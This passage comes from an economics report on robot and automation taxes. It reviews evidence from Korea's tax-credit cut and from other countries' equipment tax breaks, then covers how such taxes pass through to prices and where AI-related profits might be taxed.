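To measure the effect on individual firms, the economists matched companies that lost part of the credit with similar companies that kept it. Such matches exist because a Korean firm with modest sales does not count as small if it belongs to a large business group. Affected firms cut their yearly investment by about 2.8 per cent of their total assets relative to the matched firms. The economists then split the sample in half by an index of how hard it is for a firm to raise money, which treats young and small companies as constrained and older and larger ones as unconstrained. The table gives the change in affected firms relative to matched firms. An asterisk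 marks results that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the reform had no effect.

| | All firms | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, in points of total assets | −2.8* | +0.3 | −5.5* |
| Number of employees | +2.0% | +4.4%* | +1.9% |
| Spending on staff | −0.3% | +1.3% | −0.4% |
| Sales | +1.1% | +5.8%* | +1.3% |
| Operating profit | +6.2% | +18.6%* | +3.3% |

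Holtmann and colleagues interpret the table as showing two different reactions. Firms with easy access to money bought fewer robots, spent the money on other equipment and more workers instead, and did better as a result. This would mean that the old credit had paid them to buy machines they did not need. Firms that were short of money simply invested less.

### Is the fall too big?

The cut itself was small. The chapter works through a $100,000 machine that the firm writes off over ten years, at a 24 per cent tax rate and a 5 per cent discount rate. With the 5 per cent credit, the deductions and the credit are together worth $24,459 on the day of purchase, so the machine costs the firm $75,541 after tax. With the 3 per cent credit it costs $77,541, which is 2.6 per cent more. If a 2.6 per cent rise in cost reduced purchases by 28 per cent, the elasticity is between 10 and 11. (Using ITIF's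 mistaken rates would halve it.)

An elasticity that high is hard to reconcile with the adoption rule. A 2.6 per cent increase raises a robot's user cost of $15,000 a year by about $400, too little to stop a firm from buying even the sorting robot, which saved $1,000. The credit alone could explain the fall only if more than a quarter of the robots that Korean firms were about to buy would have saved them less than $400 a year each.

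Many firms did not face the increase because they did not claim the credit. Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach used Korean tax returns to study the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024). According to Braun, they found that only about 5 per cent of small firms and almost 25 per cent of large ones claimed the credit. Firms that buy robots probably claimed it more often than others. But if claimants bought only half of the robots, their purchases would have had to fall by 56 per cent to produce the total fall.

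The firm-level results have the same problem. The average company in the sample invested 6 per cent of its assets a year. Even if it spent all of that on eligible machines, losing two points of credit cost it 0.12 per cent of its assets. Constrained firms cut investment by more than forty times that amount. Being short of cash can make a firm cut investment by more than it lost, but hardly by forty times as much.

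Part of the answer is that the margin of error around the comparison with Japan is so wide that a fall of 3 per cent fits the data about as well as a fall of 50 per cent. At 3 per cent, the elasticity would be a little over 1, which would not be surprising.

Korea also raised its corporate tax rate in 2018, from 22 to 25 per cent on taxable income above 300 billion won (about $230 million). Choi, Hwang and Jung (2024), in *Tax-Induced Changes in Competitive Dynamics*, found that companies paying the new rate reduced their net investment by 5.6 per cent of their fixed assets compared with firms in industries the rate did not affect. Holtmann and colleagues left these very large companies out of the firm-level sample, but the robot counts include them, and they probably buy many robots. By the user cost formula, the higher rate made a machine only about 1 per cent more expensive, so this fall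 in investment is also larger than the formula predicts. The companies may have expected the new government to raise taxes further, or their markets may have been weakening for unrelated reasons.

Choi and colleagues also found that companies that did not pay the new rate, but competed with those that did, increased their yearly investment by 3.4 points of fixed assets, almost a quarter more than their average. Comparing taxed firms with these rivals counts the shift in investment twice, once as the taxed firm's fall and again as the rival's rise. When the large companies were compared only with rivals, their investment fell by 11.5 per cent of fixed assets instead of 5.6. This double counting could also inflate the results for the automation credit, because the small firms that kept their 7 per cent credit often compete with the firms whose credit fell by two points.

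Japan is an awkward comparison too, although its tax changes don't explain the puzzle. Larger Japanese firms lost a generous tax break for new equipment at the end of March 2017, nine months before the Korean cut. That should have lowered Japanese robot purchases as well, making Korea's relative fall look smaller than it was. But Japanese installations vary a lot from year to year, and a strong period after 2017 would make Korea's fall look larger.

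Early buying might account for some of the rest. Firms knew by August 2017 that the credit would shrink, so they had a few months to buy before it did. That would raise purchases in 2017 and lower them in 2018 without changing the total. The company accounts partly fit this, because the investment gap is large in 2018 and narrows in the next two years. But the gap widens again in 2021, and Korean robot installations started falling in 2017, when early buying should have raised them.

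A small change in the number of robots that firms want can also greatly change the number they buy. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and replaces 100 a year. If a higher price makes it want only 970, it buys 70 in the first year, a fall of 30 per cent, and 97 the next. This could explain a one-year drop in purchases, but the gap with Japan lasted four years. A 28 per cent gap over four years means the company buys 112 fewer robots, so it would have to want a total stock about 9 per cent smaller, which still implies an elasticity of more than 3.

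The Korean estimate is not the only high one. Braun cites research finding that investment fell by 17 to 20 per cent when a 40 per cent bonus depreciation ended. That rule let firms deduct 40 per cent of a machine's price at once. On the assumptions of the Korean example, losing it makes a machine 2.3 per cent more expensive, which implies an elasticity between 7 and 9. Either firms respond to equipment taxes more strongly than the simple adoption rule suggests, or studies that compare favoured with unfavoured firms tend to overstate the response.

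The effect of a robot tax depends on how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.3, a 10 per cent tax would reduce purchases by about 12 per cent. At an elasticity of 10, it would reduce them by more than 60 per cent, and a rate of about 11 per cent would raise the most revenue. The Korean reform makes it likely that a tax on buying robots reduces purchases. It is weak evidence for a fall as large as 28 per cent, and the cut in the tax credit was probably only one of several causes.

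### Jobs and pay in Korea

Supporters of a robot tax hope that firms will keep or hire workers instead of buying machines. The abstract of the 2025 version of the paper by Holtmann and colleagues reports that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average increase is 2 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Only unconstrained firms show a clear increase, of about 4 per cent. Their spending on staff barely changed, so the new employees were probably low-paid.

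Even that contrast is uncertain, because the estimates for the two groups, 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, differ by less than the margin of error. The unconstrained firms' operating profit also rose by almost 19 per cent, which is a lot to attribute to losing a small subsidy. These firms may have been growing faster after 2018 for other reasons and hiring more people as a result. The economists tried to trace the gains back to changes in investment but could not, because the reform had no measurable effect on how much this group invested.

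Kang, Lee and Quach reach a similar estimate with a different method, based mainly on the revenue thresholds that determine a firm's size class. Among firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8 per cent, as Braun reports, and earnings per worker fell. The agreement between the two methods makes a rise of about 4 per cent in some firms more convincing. If the estimates are right, the reform preserved or created some jobs, most of them lower-paid.

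### Reforms that made machines cheaper

Japan's tax break, which ran from January 2014 to March 2017, was a much bigger change than Korea's. Firms could deduct the full price of advanced equipment immediately or take a credit of up to 5 per cent, though the terms were less generous in the final year. Small and medium firms had similar breaks before and afterwards, but firms with more than 1,000 employees qualified only during this period. Under the assumptions of the Korean example, the full deduction makes a machine 5.6 per cent cheaper.

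Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, used the window to measure what happens when a firm has a reason to buy robots unrelated to its own sales. They surveyed 13,000 manufacturers, asking accounting departments to look up every robot bought since 2010 in the firm's register of assets, and 1,681 replied. To check whether the firms that replied were unusual, the economists sent reminders to a random half, which raised the response rate from 10.8 to 14.9 per cent. They then compared reluctant with willing respondents, and the bias from non-response appeared to be small.

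Firms that qualified for the tax break bought more robots. They did not cut their production staff, and their total employment rose in the one to three years after a purchase. The evidence on robot purchases is stronger than the evidence on employment. Part of the employment result comes from following firms before and after they bought robots, and a firm that expects more orders may buy robots and hire people at the same time. When the economists used only the purchases that the tax break caused, they found what they call partial evidence that sales and employment rose after a delay.

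Older Japanese tax changes, in 2003 and 2008, covered computing. Takizawa and Miyagawa (2019), in a Japanese-language study, found that the extra investment in information technology left firms' total headcount unchanged in the short run, though firms employed more IT staff of their own. Productivity barely changed. Of the reforms discussed here, this is the closest to a tax on software, although the software of 2008 could do far fewer office jobs than an AI agent can.

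Finland directly subsidised new technology in manufacturing. Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri (2022) compared firms that received the subsidy with similar firms that did not. The subsidy sharply increased technology investment. Employment also rose, and the mix of skills in the workforce stayed the same. The explanation, which Braun also summarises, is that firms used the machines to make new kinds of product and seldom to make the old ones with fewer people. A subsidy in the Chinese manufacturing city of Dongguan paid firms specifically to replace workers with machines, but the firms that got the money still advertised more jobs, according to research cited by Park and Shin (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence and Robots*.

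The largest body of evidence is American. From 2001, US governments repeatedly let firms deduct part of an equipment purchase immediately. This helped firms that buy long-lived machines much more than firms that buy computers, because computers already qualified for fast deductions. Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) used this difference and tax returns to estimate the effect on investment. The deductions raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10 per cent in the early 2000s and 17 per cent between 2008 and 2010, an elasticity of about 7. Firms that were short of money reacted 1.5 to 2.6 times as strongly as others. There is therefore a precedent for the difference in Korea between firms that were short of money and those that were not, although the size of the Korean difference is implausible.

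Mark Curtis and colleagues, in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), used census records of manufacturing plants to study how the same US rule affected jobs. Plants that gained more from the rule invested more and employed more people, especially production workers. Average pay and productivity did not rise. The economists concluded that cheaper machines lowered the plants' overall costs, which let them produce more and hire more workers to do so.

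The 2017 tax act combined full expensing of equipment with a cut in the corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2024) estimated that firms with an average-sized tax cut increased their US investment by about 20 per cent relative to firms whose taxes did not change. This is evidence that taxes on capital affect investment, but the act made every kind of equipment cheaper, so the estimate does not show how many of the new machines replaced workers.

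Evidence from Europe gives less reason to think that tax policy controls the pace of automation. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no sign that changes in European tax systems had driven excessive automation. European governments may simply have changed the relative taxes on machines and workers too little to have a noticeable effect.

### Why both kinds of reform seem to raise employment

The results on jobs appear to conflict. Some Korean firms hired more people when machines became more expensive, while Japanese, Finnish and American firms hired more when machines became cheaper.

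Studies that simply compare firms with and without robots do not help to choose between them. Park and Shin matched Korean firms that used robots with similar firms that did not, and found that the robot users increased employment. Bank of Korea researchers found a 2 per cent fall in employment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. Firms buy robots when their prospects change, so a small difference in method can reverse the result.

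The tax studies' results may differ because the reforms affected different machines. The US rule covered almost all long-lived equipment, including machines that need operators, so it made the whole business cheaper to run. The Korean credit was only for automation, in the country with the most robots per worker. Korean firms had probably already automated the jobs where robots saved the most, so the purchases that depended on two points of credit would have been so-so automation. Without those purchases, a firm loses little output and still needs people to do the work. The Finnish firms' new products also fit this explanation, because a machine that makes something new has no worker to replace.

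The other explanation is that firm-level studies don't account for jobs lost at competing firms. Suppose a subsidy lets one furniture maker cut its prices and hire eight people, while a competitor without the subsidy loses customers and lets eight people go. Total employment has not changed, but a comparison of the two firms shows a difference of sixteen jobs. Choi and colleagues' result on Korean rivals makes this a serious possibility, because it shows that firms in the same industry react to each other's taxes. The bias can also run the other way. When Korean firms with a smaller tax credit lost business to small competitors, some of their workers may have moved to those competitors.

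In firm-level studies, taxes on machines reduced purchases and tax breaks increased them. When governments made equipment in general cheaper, the firms that bought it usually ended up with more workers, so a broad equipment tax could reduce employment at the firms that pay it. A tax only on barely profitable robots might save a few jobs, but in Korea the increase in jobs was small, uncertain and concentrated in low-paid work.

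## How the tax reaches consumer prices

Critics of automation taxes expect firms that still install taxed machines to pass the tax on to their customers. Whether customers pay it depends mostly on which producer has the highest costs among those needed to meet demand, because the market price has to cover that producer's costs. If it did not, that producer would stop, some customers would go without, and they would bid the price back up. Producers with lower costs sell at the same price and keep the difference.

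### A one-dollar tax on a ten-dollar mug

Suppose a region buys 1,000 mugs a week. Small workshops can make any number of them by hand at $10 each. Factories can make the same mugs with machines, and their cost includes the normal return on the machines. The government then puts a $1 tax on every machine-made mug.

Suppose machines make a mug for $7, but the factories have only enough machines to make 600 mugs a week. The workshops make the other 400 for $10 each, so mugs sell for $10 and the machines' owners earn $3 of rent on each mug they make. The tax raises the owners' cost to $8. If they charged more than $10, customers would turn to the workshops, so the price stays at $10 and the owners pay the whole tax, which cuts their rent to $2.

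If competing factories have enough of these machines to make all 1,000 mugs, they undercut one another until the price falls to $7, where they earn only the normal return. When the tax raises every factory's cost to $8, the price rises to $8, since no factory can sell for less without losing money. Consumers pay the whole tax, although a mug still costs them $2 less than a handmade one.

If the machines are instead only slightly cheaper than hand work, at $9.50 a mug, the tax raises their cost to $10.50. The workshops keep their workers, the price stays at $10 and the government collects nothing. Without the tax, competing factories would have brought the price down to $9.50, so consumers lose a saving of 50 cents a mug and nobody receives it. ITIF's complaint about price cuts that never happen applies here.

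| Machines in the market | Price without the tax | Price with the tax | Who loses | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 a mug, enough for 600 mugs | $10 | $10 | Machine owners | $600 |
| $7 a mug, enough for everyone | $7 | $8 | Consumers | $1,000 |
| $9.50 a mug, enough for everyone | $9.50 | $10 | Consumers, who miss a price cut | $0 |

A tax office therefore cannot tell from a factory's low profits whether its machines save a lot or a little. Competing factories with $7 machines save $3 a mug compared with hand work, but they earn only the normal return because competition has already passed that saving on to buyers. Factories with $9.50 machines would earn just as little, but their machines save only 50 cents a mug. The tax would have to exceed $3 a mug to make the $7 machines more expensive than hand work, but only 50 cents to do the same to the $9.50 machines. Critics who expect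 higher prices are thinking of the $7 machines, and critics who expect firms to stop automating are thinking of the $9.50 machines.

The cost of hand work also limits the price. A tax of $4 would raise the cost of a $7 mug to $11, but the price would rise only to $10, the cost of making one by hand, and the workshops would get their customers back. That limit falls if automation elsewhere pushes down wages, because workshops' costs fall too. Some products have no such limit. Nobody could pay people to read and summarise every document in a large archive overnight, so if AI suppliers compete for that work, a token tax can raise its price with no human competition to limit the increase.

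A shortage of machines may not last. Owners who earn $3 a mug want more machines, and once they have enough, the price falls. A tax that cuts their earnings to $2 a mug may slow this down, and during the delay consumers pay $10 for a mug that would otherwise cost $8, including the tax. How long owners can keep earning the $3 depends on what keeps competitors out.

### How much of the tax sellers pass on

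The people in the mug example buy 1,000 mugs whatever the price, which is why the tax falls entirely on one side. Usually buyers respond to a higher price and sellers respond to a lower one. Consider a tax equal to 1 per cent of the price, and call the pass-through ρ. Buyers pay ρ per cent more, so they buy ρ × D per cent less, where D is the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Sellers keep (1 − ρ) per cent less on each unit, so they make (1 − ρ) × S per cent less, where S is the elasticity of supply. In a competitive market the two reductions have to match, or unsold stock or empty shelves would move the price again. Setting ρ × D equal to (1 − ρ) × S gives

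pass-through = S ÷ (S + D)

With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, buyers pay a third of the tax. Supply responds this weakly in the first months, when factories already own their machines and will run them at any price that covers running costs. Over several years, owners can choose not to replace worn-out machines. If the supply elasticity rises to 9, buyers pay 90 per cent of the tax. A study that measures prices soon after a tax change can therefore miss much of what consumers eventually pay.

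Sellers that the tax does not reach reduce the pass-through, because customers can switch to them. If taxed sellers have a share s of the market, and U is the supply elasticity of the untaxed ones, the formula becomes

pass-through = s × S ÷ (s × S + (1 − s) × U + D)

Suppose taxed sellers have 60 per cent of the market, taxed and untaxed sellers both have a supply elasticity of 5, and the demand elasticity is 1. Buyers then pay half of the tax, compared with 83 per cent if it covered every seller. The hand workshops are an extreme case of untaxed competition. They can supply any number of mugs at $10, so U is infinite and the pass-through is zero.

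Untaxed imports also limit how far prices can rise. If foreign factories can deliver machine-made mugs for $7.40, the domestic price cannot go above $7.40, and domestic factories with a cost of $8 close or move abroad. Consumers pay 40 cents more than before the tax, which covers shipping, and the government collects nothing. The government could charge the same tax at the border, but a customs officer cannot tell from a mug whether a machine made it. Services are even harder to protect. A foreign bookkeeping firm that buys its AI tokens in its own country can email the finished accounts, so a domestic token tax would give it an advantage over domestic firms and leave them little room to raise their prices.

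### When one company sets the price

A company without close competitors chooses its price by weighing the profit on each sale against the customers it would lose. For example, one company might own all the mug machines and make each mug for $7. Demand is a straight line, with no buyers at $11 and another 1,000 mugs sold each week for every dollar off the price. The company earns the most by charging $9, halfway between its cost and $11. It sells 2,000 mugs a week and makes $4,000.

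The dollar tax raises the company's cost per mug to $8 and its best price to $9.50, because the halfway point moves by half as much as the cost. The company now sells 1,500 mugs and makes $2,250, which is $1,750 less than before. The remaining buyers pay $750 more in total, and those who stop buying lose $125 of benefit. The government receives $1,500. The company bears two-thirds of the combined loss, and buyers bear the rest.

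The result depends on the shape of demand. If the demand elasticity, D, is the same at every price, the company's most profitable price is its cost multiplied by D ÷ (D − 1), or 5/4 when D is 5. A $1 tax that raises the cost of a mug from $7 to $8 then raises its price from $8.75 to $10. The price rises by more than the tax because the company adds its usual 25 per cent to the tax as well. Its profit still falls by 41 per cent, because it sells only slightly more than half as many mugs.

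Competition from hand workshops also limits these increases. If a company would charge $12 without that competition but can charge only $10 with it, its price stays at $10 after the tax and it pays the whole dollar itself. A monopolist might therefore pass on none of the tax, half of it or more than all of it, depending on demand and the alternatives. Since nobody knows the exact shape of demand for most products, market power alone is a poor guide to who pays.

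A profit tax that lets the company deduct every cost does not change its price. With a 25 per cent tax, the monopolist with straight-line demand keeps $3,000 of its $4,000 profit at a price of $9. If it raised the price to $9.50, it would keep only about $2,810. The owners therefore pay the tax, even though they are free to raise the price.

### From the robot seller to the customer

A robot tax can change both the price that the robot's seller charges and the price that the firm using the robot charges its own customers before it affects a shopper. Suppose a warehouse pays a 5 per cent tax on the packing robot from the earlier examples, which has a price of $100,000 and a full cost of $35,000 a year. If the seller cuts its price enough to cover half the tax, the warehouse pays about $102,500 in all, and its user cost rises by $375 a year, or 1.1 per cent of the cost of the packing job. If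 packing makes up a twentieth of the warehouse's costs and the warehouse passes on the whole increase, a $20 parcel costs about a cent more. If the seller covers none of the tax, the parcel costs two cents more.

How much of the tax robot sellers would cover depends on how strongly they compete, and there are few of them. Leone (2023), in *Global Robots*, found that ten multinational companies make about 90 per cent of industrial robot sales, and that four of them, ABB, Fanuc, Kuka and Yaskawa, make 54 per cent. About two-thirds of what a factory pays for a robot is for services such as adapting it to the job and installing it, so a company without a branch nearby has little chance of a sale. Leone used each company's share of the branches in a region to estimate its market share there, based on some 600 branches listed on the companies' websites.

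In his model, each company first decides which of twelve regional markets to enter, paying a fixed cost for each, and then sets its prices. The elasticity of demand it faces is σ − (σ − 1)s, where s is its market share and σ measures how easily buyers switch between brands. Using Leone's later estimate of 3.84 for σ, a company with a fifth of the market faces an elasticity of 3.27 and charges 44 per cent more than its costs. If a rival leaves and the company's share grows to a quarter, the elasticity falls to 3.13 and the markup rises to 47 per cent, which raises the price of its robots by 2 per cent.

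Leone used the model to simulate a 5 per cent robot tax across the European Union, with the revenue going to EU households as cash. He ran it once with the sellers' markets and mark-ups fixed, and once with the sellers free to change both. In the second run, some sellers leave the EU because the smaller market no longer covers the cost of their branches, and those that stay raise their mark-ups. The table shows the results from the 2023 paper and Leone's April 2024 revision.

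| Effect of a 5% EU robot tax in the EU | 2023, sellers fixed | 2023, sellers respond | 2024, sellers fixed | 2024, sellers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price firms pay for robots | +4.99% | +5.74% | +5.25% | +5.52% |
| Robots in use | −6.8% | −9.8% | −4.9% | −5.7% |
| Producer prices | +2.97% | +3.19% | +1.92% | +1.95% |
| Consumer prices | not given | not given | +0.67% | +0.92% |
| Output | −2.4% | −2.8% | −1.8% | −2.4% |

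The firms that buy robots therefore pay slightly more than the whole tax, even though sellers with mark-ups of over 40 per cent could afford to cover some of it. In the model, the loss of competitors outweighs the cuts in mark-ups that Leone thought sellers might make to absorb part of the tax.

The 2023 paper became known for the finding that sellers' responses amplify the effects of a robot tax by about 40 per cent. That figure is roughly the average over seven outcomes, and half of it comes from one of them, the real pay of routine workers. Sellers' responses raise the gain in that pay from 0.21 to 0.50 per cent. The average amplification for the other six outcomes is 21 per cent. The amplification is 15 per cent for robot prices and 7 per cent for producer prices. In the 2024 revision, Leone puts the overall amplification at about 20 per cent. The abstract of his 2026 version still reports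 amplification but gives no percentage.

Producer prices rise by about 2 or 3 per cent, far more than the extra cent on a parcel, because the model assumes that robots and routine workers are perfect substitutes. The wages of routine workers therefore always match the price of robots, and a 5 per cent robot tax raises them by about 5 per cent as well. Most of the price increase pays for these higher wages. The 2024 revision counts everyone in farming and manufacturing as a routine worker, but few of them do a job that a robot could take over at the same cost, so the model probably overstates the effect on prices by a wide margin. Producer prices rise less in the 2024 revision mainly because Leone lowered the combined share of income going to robots and routine workers from 60 to 34 per cent.

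Consumer prices rise by less than producer prices because EU households also buy foreign goods, and buy more of them when EU goods become more expensive. But letting the sellers respond adds 0.25 percentage points to consumer prices and only 0.03 to EU producer prices, so most of the extra increase must come from more expensive imports. In the 2024 revision, consumer prices outside the EU also rise, by about 0.6 per cent if the sellers don't respond and by about a quarter more than that if they do.

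The robot market may have changed since 2019 to 2021, the years Leone's data cover. None of his ten companies is headquartered in China, but Chinese makers supplied more than half of the robots installed in China in 2024, according to the Jacques Delors Institute, a European think tank. When Leone simulated the entry of a large Chinese seller, mark-ups and robot prices fell everywhere. With more rivals ready to step in, each seller that left the EU would matter less, and the amplification would probably be smaller.

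Firms in the model also respond weakly to robot prices. They use 1 to 1.7 per cent fewer robots for each 1 per cent increase in price, whereas the Korean estimate, taken at face value, implies a fall of more than 3 per cent. If real firms respond that strongly, more sellers would leave the market than in the model, and the remaining ones might raise their mark-ups more.

### No price data from US robot duties yet

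A duty on imported robots would show how sellers and buyers split a robot tax in practice. In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security (Thompson Hine, *Department of Commerce Initiates Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, 2025). Such an investigation can lead to duties. On 28 October 2026, President Trump declared that they do, but he ordered trade talks and set no new duty rate (EconoTimes, *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open*, 2026). The talks can run until 26 April 2027, and there were no new duties as of mid-November 2026 (Sun, *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, 2026).

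The robot duties have not been imposed, so there are no price changes to study. If they are, US robot makers would not have to pay them, which would normally limit how much of the duty buyers pay. But the United States imports most of its factory robots, according to the White House (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*). With few domestic robots to switch to, US factories would probably pay a large part of the duty at first.

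### What happened to shop prices when corporate taxes changed

The Korean studies measured robot purchases, investment and jobs, but had no data on consumer prices. The closest evidence on prices concerns corporate taxes. *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices* (Baker, Sun and Yannelis, 2020) matches the prices of individual barcoded products in US shops with the taxes of the companies that make them, and compares where products are made with where they are sold. If Iowa raises its corporate tax and a biscuit made there becomes more expensive in Oregon, a change in Oregon's demand for biscuits is unlikely to be the reason.

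Baker and his colleagues found that prices rose with the tax, with a net-of-tax elasticity of 0.24. This means that the price goes up by 0.24 per cent when the share of profit that a company keeps falls by 1 per cent. Raising a 21 per cent tax by one percentage point reduces that share from 79 to 78 cents in the dollar, or by 1.3 per cent, which implies a price increase of about 0.3 per cent. They found no effect on the prices of firms whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead of corporate tax, or in states that tax companies only according to where they sell, so that the location of the factory does not matter. Both checks make it more likely that the corporate tax caused the price increases.

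Baker and colleagues' estimates changed a good deal between versions of their paper. In September 2019, they reported an elasticity of 0.27 and put consumers' share of the tax at 41 per cent. In March 2020 the figures were 0.17 and 31 per cent. In a draft of August 2023 they were 0.24 and over 40 per cent, and in the current abstract they are 0.24 and about half. The share is now higher than in 2019 although the elasticity is lower, so the economists must also have changed how they calculate the share from the elasticity.

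The finding on which households are most affected also reversed between versions. The two early versions found larger price effects on cheaper items and on products that low-income households buy. The current abstract reports larger effects on expensive items, on products that high-income households buy, and in less competitive markets. This matters a lot for a basic income, because poor households lose more of the payment if the tax raises the price of their groceries.

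Official estimates leave out this effect. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Baker and colleagues note that the Congressional Budget Office assumes that none of the corporate tax reaches consumer prices and that shareholders bear three-quarters of it, while the US Treasury assigns over four-fifths to capital income. If even the lowest of their own estimates is right, the tables that Congress would use to judge a higher corporate tax leave out almost a third of the burden.

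Germany is a better place to test the result, because its municipalities set their own business tax and change it often. Dedola, Osbat and Reinelt (2025), in *Market Power and the Heterogeneous Pass-through of Corporate Taxes to Consumer Prices*, studied 1,058 tax changes between 2013 and 2017 that affected 4,754 makers of food and personal care products and almost 125,000 of their products. Like the US economists, they looked only at prices in shops outside the region where the maker paid the tax. When a municipality raised its rate by one percentage point, prices of the affected products elsewhere in Germany rose by 0.3 per cent on average within a year, close to what the US elasticity implies.

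Market power increased the pass-through. For the same product, the price rose over 0.3 points more where its market share was in the top tenth than where it was in the bottom tenth. The increase was also about 0.2 points larger at retailers with a large share of sales in that type of product than at those with a small share. This weakens the argument that owners with rents will pay an automation tax themselves, since the makers with the strongest market position passed on the most. They behaved more like the company that adds a percentage to its costs than the mug company that passes on half.

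A corporate tax should not raise prices if firms can deduct every cost immediately, but German firms in those years had to spread the deductions for most equipment over several years. With a combined German corporate rate of 30 per cent and deductions worth 80 cents per euro invested, one more percentage point of tax raises the user cost of a machine by 0.38 per cent. If machines and buildings make up a third of a product's cost, the product costs 0.13 per cent more to make, which is less than half the price increase that Dedola and colleagues found. This channel could explain their full figure only if the deductions were worth less than half the price of the investment.

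The increase is also large compared with the tax. When the rate rises by a point, a company whose taxable profit is 10 per cent of its sales owes an extra 10 cents on every €100 of sales, but a price increase of 0.3 per cent costs its customers 30 cents. The two amounts would match only if taxable profit were 30 per cent of sales. A few strong brands may earn that much, but most food makers don't. Companies can pass on more than the whole tax, as the mug example shows, so this does not prove the estimate wrong, but it is a reason for caution about applying a figure from one industry and one year to a whole economy.

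The studies also measured taxes that one producer paid while most of its competitors did not. In more than 60 per cent of the German municipalities, the data included only one producer. A national tax would raise domestic competitors' costs too, so customers would have fewer untaxed products to turn to and prices could rise more. Dedola and colleagues cite two studies of federal corporate taxes in the United States, Mertens and Ravn (2013) and Cloyne and colleagues (2023), which found that increases reduce output and raise inflation. But a national tax also leaves investors with fewer places to move their money, so they bear more of the burden.

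If the US elasticity held for a national increase in the corporate tax rate from 21 to 28 per cent, the affected companies' prices would rise by about 2 per cent. That estimate is probably too high under current law, because with full expensing a higher rate doesn't raise the cost of equipment that firms buy with shareholders' money. New shops and offices would still become more expensive, and retailers would pass on some of that cost.

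## Where automation earns profits that can be taxed

The studies of shop prices measured the effects of taxes on whole profits, which include the normal return. A tax that takes only rent, the profit above that return, should neither raise prices nor stop investment. Rent is therefore the best source of money for a basic income, provided that it exists, lasts, and can be told apart from other income by tax officials.

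### Barriers that keep competitors out

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, trace innovators' rents to barriers against new competitors. Sometimes only a few people have the necessary skill. The threat of a price war can also keep rivals out. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion developing software that costs $1 per job to run, and charges $3. If a rival spent another $1 billion on equally good software, the first company would cut its price to $1 and the rival would never recover its money, so the rival stays out and the price remains $3. Patents also keep competitors out, and so can secrecy. Many AI developers sell access to a model but keep secret its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds.

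If many equally able groups can try to innovate, Korinek and Stiglitz predict that developers will keep joining the race until the expected prize only just covers the cost of competing for it, which leaves no rent on average. One developer may still make a fortune while the rest lose their money, and part of that fortune may be profit that a competitor would otherwise have made.

A firm that automates early can earn a rent without a patent. The packing robot from the earlier examples saved its warehouse $15,000 a year. If competitors take three years to install the same robot and bring prices down, those savings are worth about $41,000 on the day of purchase. If they install it next month, customers get the savings almost at once through lower prices. Some of the $41,000 may not be rent, because if the warehouse had first spent $30,000 on robots that did not work, most of the gain would only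 repay those trials. Economists call such income a quasi-rent because it looks like rent once the money is spent, but nobody would have spent the money without expecting it. A heavy tax on it would leave existing robots in place but discourage the next warehouse from experimenting.

Land continues to earn rent because nobody can make more of it. Korinek and Stiglitz model an economy in which machines do the same work as people and firms can build as many machines as they like. Whatever firms cannot build, such as land, eventually limits growth, and its owners receive the gains while real wages fall. A tax on those owners does not reduce output, because the land is still there afterwards. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) add satellite orbits and deposits of rare earths, which are used in computer hardware, to the possible sources of such rent. They warn that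 some of these only look fixed, since prospectors may find new deposits if the reward is high enough.

Rent from land and other natural resources is small at present. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites research that puts the share of income from natural resources below 5 per cent and finds that it has changed little over time. Even a tax that took all of this rent could raise no more than 5 per cent of income, and valuers would first have to separate the value of land from that of the buildings on it.

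Electricity can also be scarce. A data-centre site with a large grid connection earns a rent while other sites wait for theirs, but that rent should fade as companies build power stations and lines. Growiec and colleagues discuss a tax on electricity, which is easy to collect because meters already record each customer's use. But it would fall on all electricity used, not only on the rent from well-connected sites.

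### Profits along the AI supply chain

The clearest sign of rent in the AI industry is at the chip designer Nvidia. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, slightly more than double its revenue a year earlier. Its products cost about a quarter of the $115.8 billion to make. After research and other expenses, its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents for each dollar of sales.

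Some of that is a normal return, but probably not much. The company has promised its suppliers $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the results, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Even if Nvidia already had that much money tied up in its business and its investors required 10 per cent a year, the normal return would be about $10 billion a quarter, leaving almost $68 billion. Part of the remainder is still a quasi-rent, because investors backed the company for years without knowing whether its chips would succeed.

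It is unclear how long these profits will last. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, but expects to keep only 71 to 72 per cent of it after production costs, down from 74.8 per cent. Because the quarter has an extra week, gross profit per week would be about the same as before. The lower margin may mean that suppliers are charging more, and so taking some of the rent, or that a new product is expensive to make at first.

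Nvidia's profit is a cost to its customers. Companies that run very large data centres, including the biggest cloud companies, bought $60.1 billion of its products in the quarter. To earn a 5 per cent return, they need income from this equipment that covers its user cost, which is that return plus wear. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, puts wear at 18 per cent a year for AI computing as a whole, including buildings, which implies a user cost of about $14 billion in the first year. He notes that the most advanced chips are obsolete in two to three years. If the equipment lost 40 per cent of its value a year, the first-year user cost would be $27 billion. The cloud companies earn rent only on income above the true user cost, which they will not know until the chips have aged.

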